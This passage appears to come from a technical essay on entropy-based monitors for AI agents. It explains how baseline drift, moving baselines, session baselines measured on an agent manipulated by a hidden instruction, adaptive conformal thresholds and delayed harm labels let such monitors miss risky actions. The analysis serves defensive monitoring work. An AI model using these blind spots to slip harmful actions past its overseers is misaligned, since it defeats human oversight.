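This drift can mislead a monitor during a long run. Suppose the folder-tidying agent samples at a low temperature, and over several hundred steps all its entropies shrink to a third of their earlier values. The baseline's mean falls from 0.30 to 0.10 nats and its standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.13, although the files, permissions and chance of a mistake are the same. The agent then has to interpret another ambiguous file, which would have had an entropy of 1.4 at the start but now has 0.47. Later it answers a new message from the user, and this outside text brings its entropy back up to 0.5 while it chooses among harmless wordings. Under the weighting rule from the deletion example, the two kinds of baseline give these weights:

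| Late in the run | Baseline from the start | Baseline from recent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous file, 0.47 nats | $z=0.4$, weight 0.22 | $z=2.75$, weight 0.69 |
| Harmless wording, 0.50 nats | $z=0.5$, weight 0.23 | $z=3.0$, weight 0.73 |

The original baseline misses the ambiguous file, while the recent one catches it but gives even more weight to a choice of wording. Windowed variance has a similar problem because it depends on squared differences. If entropies shrink to a third, variance shrinks to a ninth, so the jump that produced a variance of 0.21 at the beginning now produces only 0.02.

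*From Simulation to Enaction* didn't test agents, whose contexts alternate between their own text and material from tools. Combined with Dong and colleagues' result, its findings suggest that an agent's entropy might fall as it writes and jump after each tool result. A monitor based on windowed variance would then partly measure how often the agent uses tools.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

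A network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data, because softmax only compares the available options. If one logit is well above the rest, its option gets nearly all the probability, even if the training data contained nothing similar to the input.

Researchers first studied this problem closely in image classifiers. In the 2010s, they found images that looked like static to people but were classified by networks with almost complete confidence. Later mathematical work explained one cause. In a common type of network, the logits change linearly once an input moves far enough from the training data in a fixed direction, so the gap between the top two usually keeps growing. If the gap between two options starts at zero and grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the likelier one has a probability of 55 per cent at a distance of 1, 88 per cent at 10 and more than 99.99 per cent at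 50.

Language models rescale their hidden states before calculating logits, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. They can still be confident on an unfamiliar subject, because it may call for very familiar wording. For example, a model may have learned the standard format of a citation without having learned anything about the study being cited.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) compared token entropy on 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, such as questions about invented diseases, nonexistent people and future events. Across four open models of four to eight billion parameters, entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.757. In five other models, some much larger, the values ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. Entropy therefore tended to be higher when the model had no answer to recall. Citations were an exception. Invented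 ones had lower entropy than real ones, so a monitor that relied on entropy would have flagged the real ones first.

The researchers also measured how useful the signal would be to someone with limited time for checking. Without checks, 75.8 per cent of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30 per cent with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 90.2 per cent. Checking the longest responses instead achieved most of that gain, reaching 87.6 per cent. Mason and Anand warn that thresholds from their balanced test won't transfer directly to other fields. They add that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, so an honest refusal and a well-known fact can have similar entropy.

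Other recent evidence is also mixed. *Absurd World* (2026) gave models problems with absurd rules, and wrong answers often had higher average entropy than right ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a small Apple model designed to run on phones and computers stated an average confidence of 98.8 per cent on factual questions. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the model also confidently answered questions based on false premises. The paper measured stated confidence rather than entropy, but its results rule out using this model's stated confidence as a substitute for entropy.

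Entropy often rises on unfamiliar inputs, but a controller can't depend on this. Entropy is most likely to fail to rise when the form is familiar but the content isn't, as in many tool calls. For example, the command to delete a file has the same format whether or not the agent understands what the file is for.

### Baselines for each session

A monitor can respond to distribution shift by measuring a new baseline in each session, which corrects for differences between models and users without labels. The cumulative-sum detector takes its baseline from the system prompt. This works for judging a user's message, since the model wrote neither text, but not for judging the agent's own output. The model's own writing would nearly always look unusually certain compared with text it had only read. For that output, a monitor would need separate baselines for reasoning, tool calls and the first tokens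 after a tool result.

A session baseline is also reliable only if the agent is working normally when the session starts. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, even when the tasks did not get harder. A baseline collected over those turns would include the decline. In some models, scores for the coherence and stability of the answers rose while accuracy fell, so a monitor that relied on those scores would have reported an improvement. The first document an agent opens might also contain a hidden instruction, and the baseline would then be measured on a manipulated agent.

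### How a moving baseline accepts slow deterioration

A baseline that keeps updating follows harmful drift as well as it follows harmless drift. Suppose the folder-tidying agent's context gradually fills with contradictory notes, and its entropy rises by 0.002 nats per step from a starting value of 0.3. The monitor moves its baseline 2 per cent of the way towards each new reading and keeps the standard deviation at 0.4.

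| Step | Entropy | Moving baseline | $z$ and weight, moving baseline | $z$ and weight, fixed baseline of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0, 0.21 | 0, 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.23 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25, 0.22 | 1.25, 0.31 |
| 500 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.25, 0.22 | 2.50, 0.64 |

By step 500, entropy has more than quadrupled, but the moving baseline never lags behind it by more than 0.1 nats. The agent switches from deleting files to moving them at about step 342 with the fixed baseline, but never switches with the moving baseline.

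In general, the lag approaches the rise per step divided by the update rate. In this example, entropy would have to rise by about 0.014 nats per step, or one nat in 73 steps, before the agent changed its behaviour. Updating the baseline more slowly would make the monitor more sensitive to deterioration, but also to harmless drift. The monitor could also sound an alarm whenever the baseline left a fixed range. But entropy might rise in the same way because the user had moved from invoices to advertising copy, and no rule that receives only entropy values can distinguish that change from deterioration.

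Even a fixed baseline can miss gradual change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) slowly corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. A monitor predicted each robot's next readings and flagged unusual prediction errors by their size, their variance over 50 steps or their rank among normal errors. In each case, the monitor almost never detected drift slower than a fairly sharp limit and almost always detected faster drift. No method detected corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle, but this test was harder because cyclical corruption stays within its maximum while steady drift keeps accumulating.

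One robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one rate of drift, it fell after an average of 25 steps and no detector responded. This robot was already unstable, and even with almost no corruption it fell in about half of the runs. Still, the result shows that a signal can arrive too late to prevent a failure, as a signal averaged over a 50-token window would for a short command.

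### Adaptive conformal thresholds

An ordinary conformal threshold relies on new cases being exchangeable with the recorded ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced this assumption with feedback. For an entropy alarm with a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the monitor would use a working rate $\alpha_t$ and adjust it after each step that proved harmless:

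$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 1 per cent and a $\gamma$ of 0.005, one false alarm lowers the working rate from 1 to about 0.5 per cent, which makes the next alarm less likely. The rate returns to 1 per cent after 99 harmless steps without an alarm.

Over $T$ such steps, the actual false-alarm rate must be within

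$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target, where $\alpha_1$ is the initial working rate. This holds however the inputs change. But with these settings, the limit is about 10 percentage points after 2,000 steps and 1 point after 20,000, so it guarantees nothing useful for a single run. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the threshold swing more. According to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), most methods of this kind adapt slowly.

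The method works best when the true value is known soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate, which they could check against the market the next day. Their adaptive predictions stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ones did not. *Green SARC* (2026) predicted the resources an agent would consume, and the actual consumption was available soon after each prediction. Limits set using short conversations covered 98.8 per cent of cases in long ones, against a target of 90 per cent, and adaptive updates brought coverage down to 90.0 per cent.

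Harm can take months to discover, as when an agent wrongly deletes a file. If the monitor treats every step without a complaint as harmless, it counts alarms on undiscovered mistakes as false, and its threshold becomes less sensitive to those mistakes. As with ordinary conformal thresholds, the guarantee also does not limit how many dangers the monitor misses.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

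A separate detector could check whether the context resembles the data used for tuning, for example by comparing the model's hidden states with recorded ones. It could then raise the safety weight for an unfamiliar tool call even if entropy was close to zero, a case that no entropy baseline can correct for.

Distribution shift also affects these detectors. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared classifiers that used different kinds of information to predict whether a model's output was reliable. Those based on hidden states did well on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new tasks, where simpler features often transferred better. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity, without predicting errors, might transfer better, but it would also flag harmless inputs, such as the new file formats and company jargon that an agent working for many customers sees every day. Such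 a detector would be most useful combined with a record of exposure, so that an unfamiliar context triggered a check only before an irreversible action.

### Fresh labels and fixed references

The other responses adjust the threshold without checking whether the relation between entropy and failure still holds. To check, someone has to examine recent steps and label each as a success or failure. When failures are rare, this takes many labelled steps. An operator would need about 1,100 from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The operator should choose some of them at random, because a sample of alarms alone would miss low-entropy failures.

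Reviewers' labelling standards can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined people's votes on pairs of answers from 18 unchanged models. The share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, but only 0.19 points remained after the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models. An operator who relabelled steps every few months might see a rising failure rate and lower the alarm threshold, even though only the reviewers' standards had changed.

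Automated judges have the same problem when their provider updates them. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an *anchor set*, a collection of examples with fixed human labels. If the judge's scores on these examples move, the judge has changed; if only its scores on new work fall, the agent or its tasks have changed. An operator could keep a similar set of recorded agent steps, including some confident mistakes, and run each new model on them before giving it access to real files. This would show how the new model's entropies differ and whether the old threshold would still catch any recorded mistakes the new model repeats.
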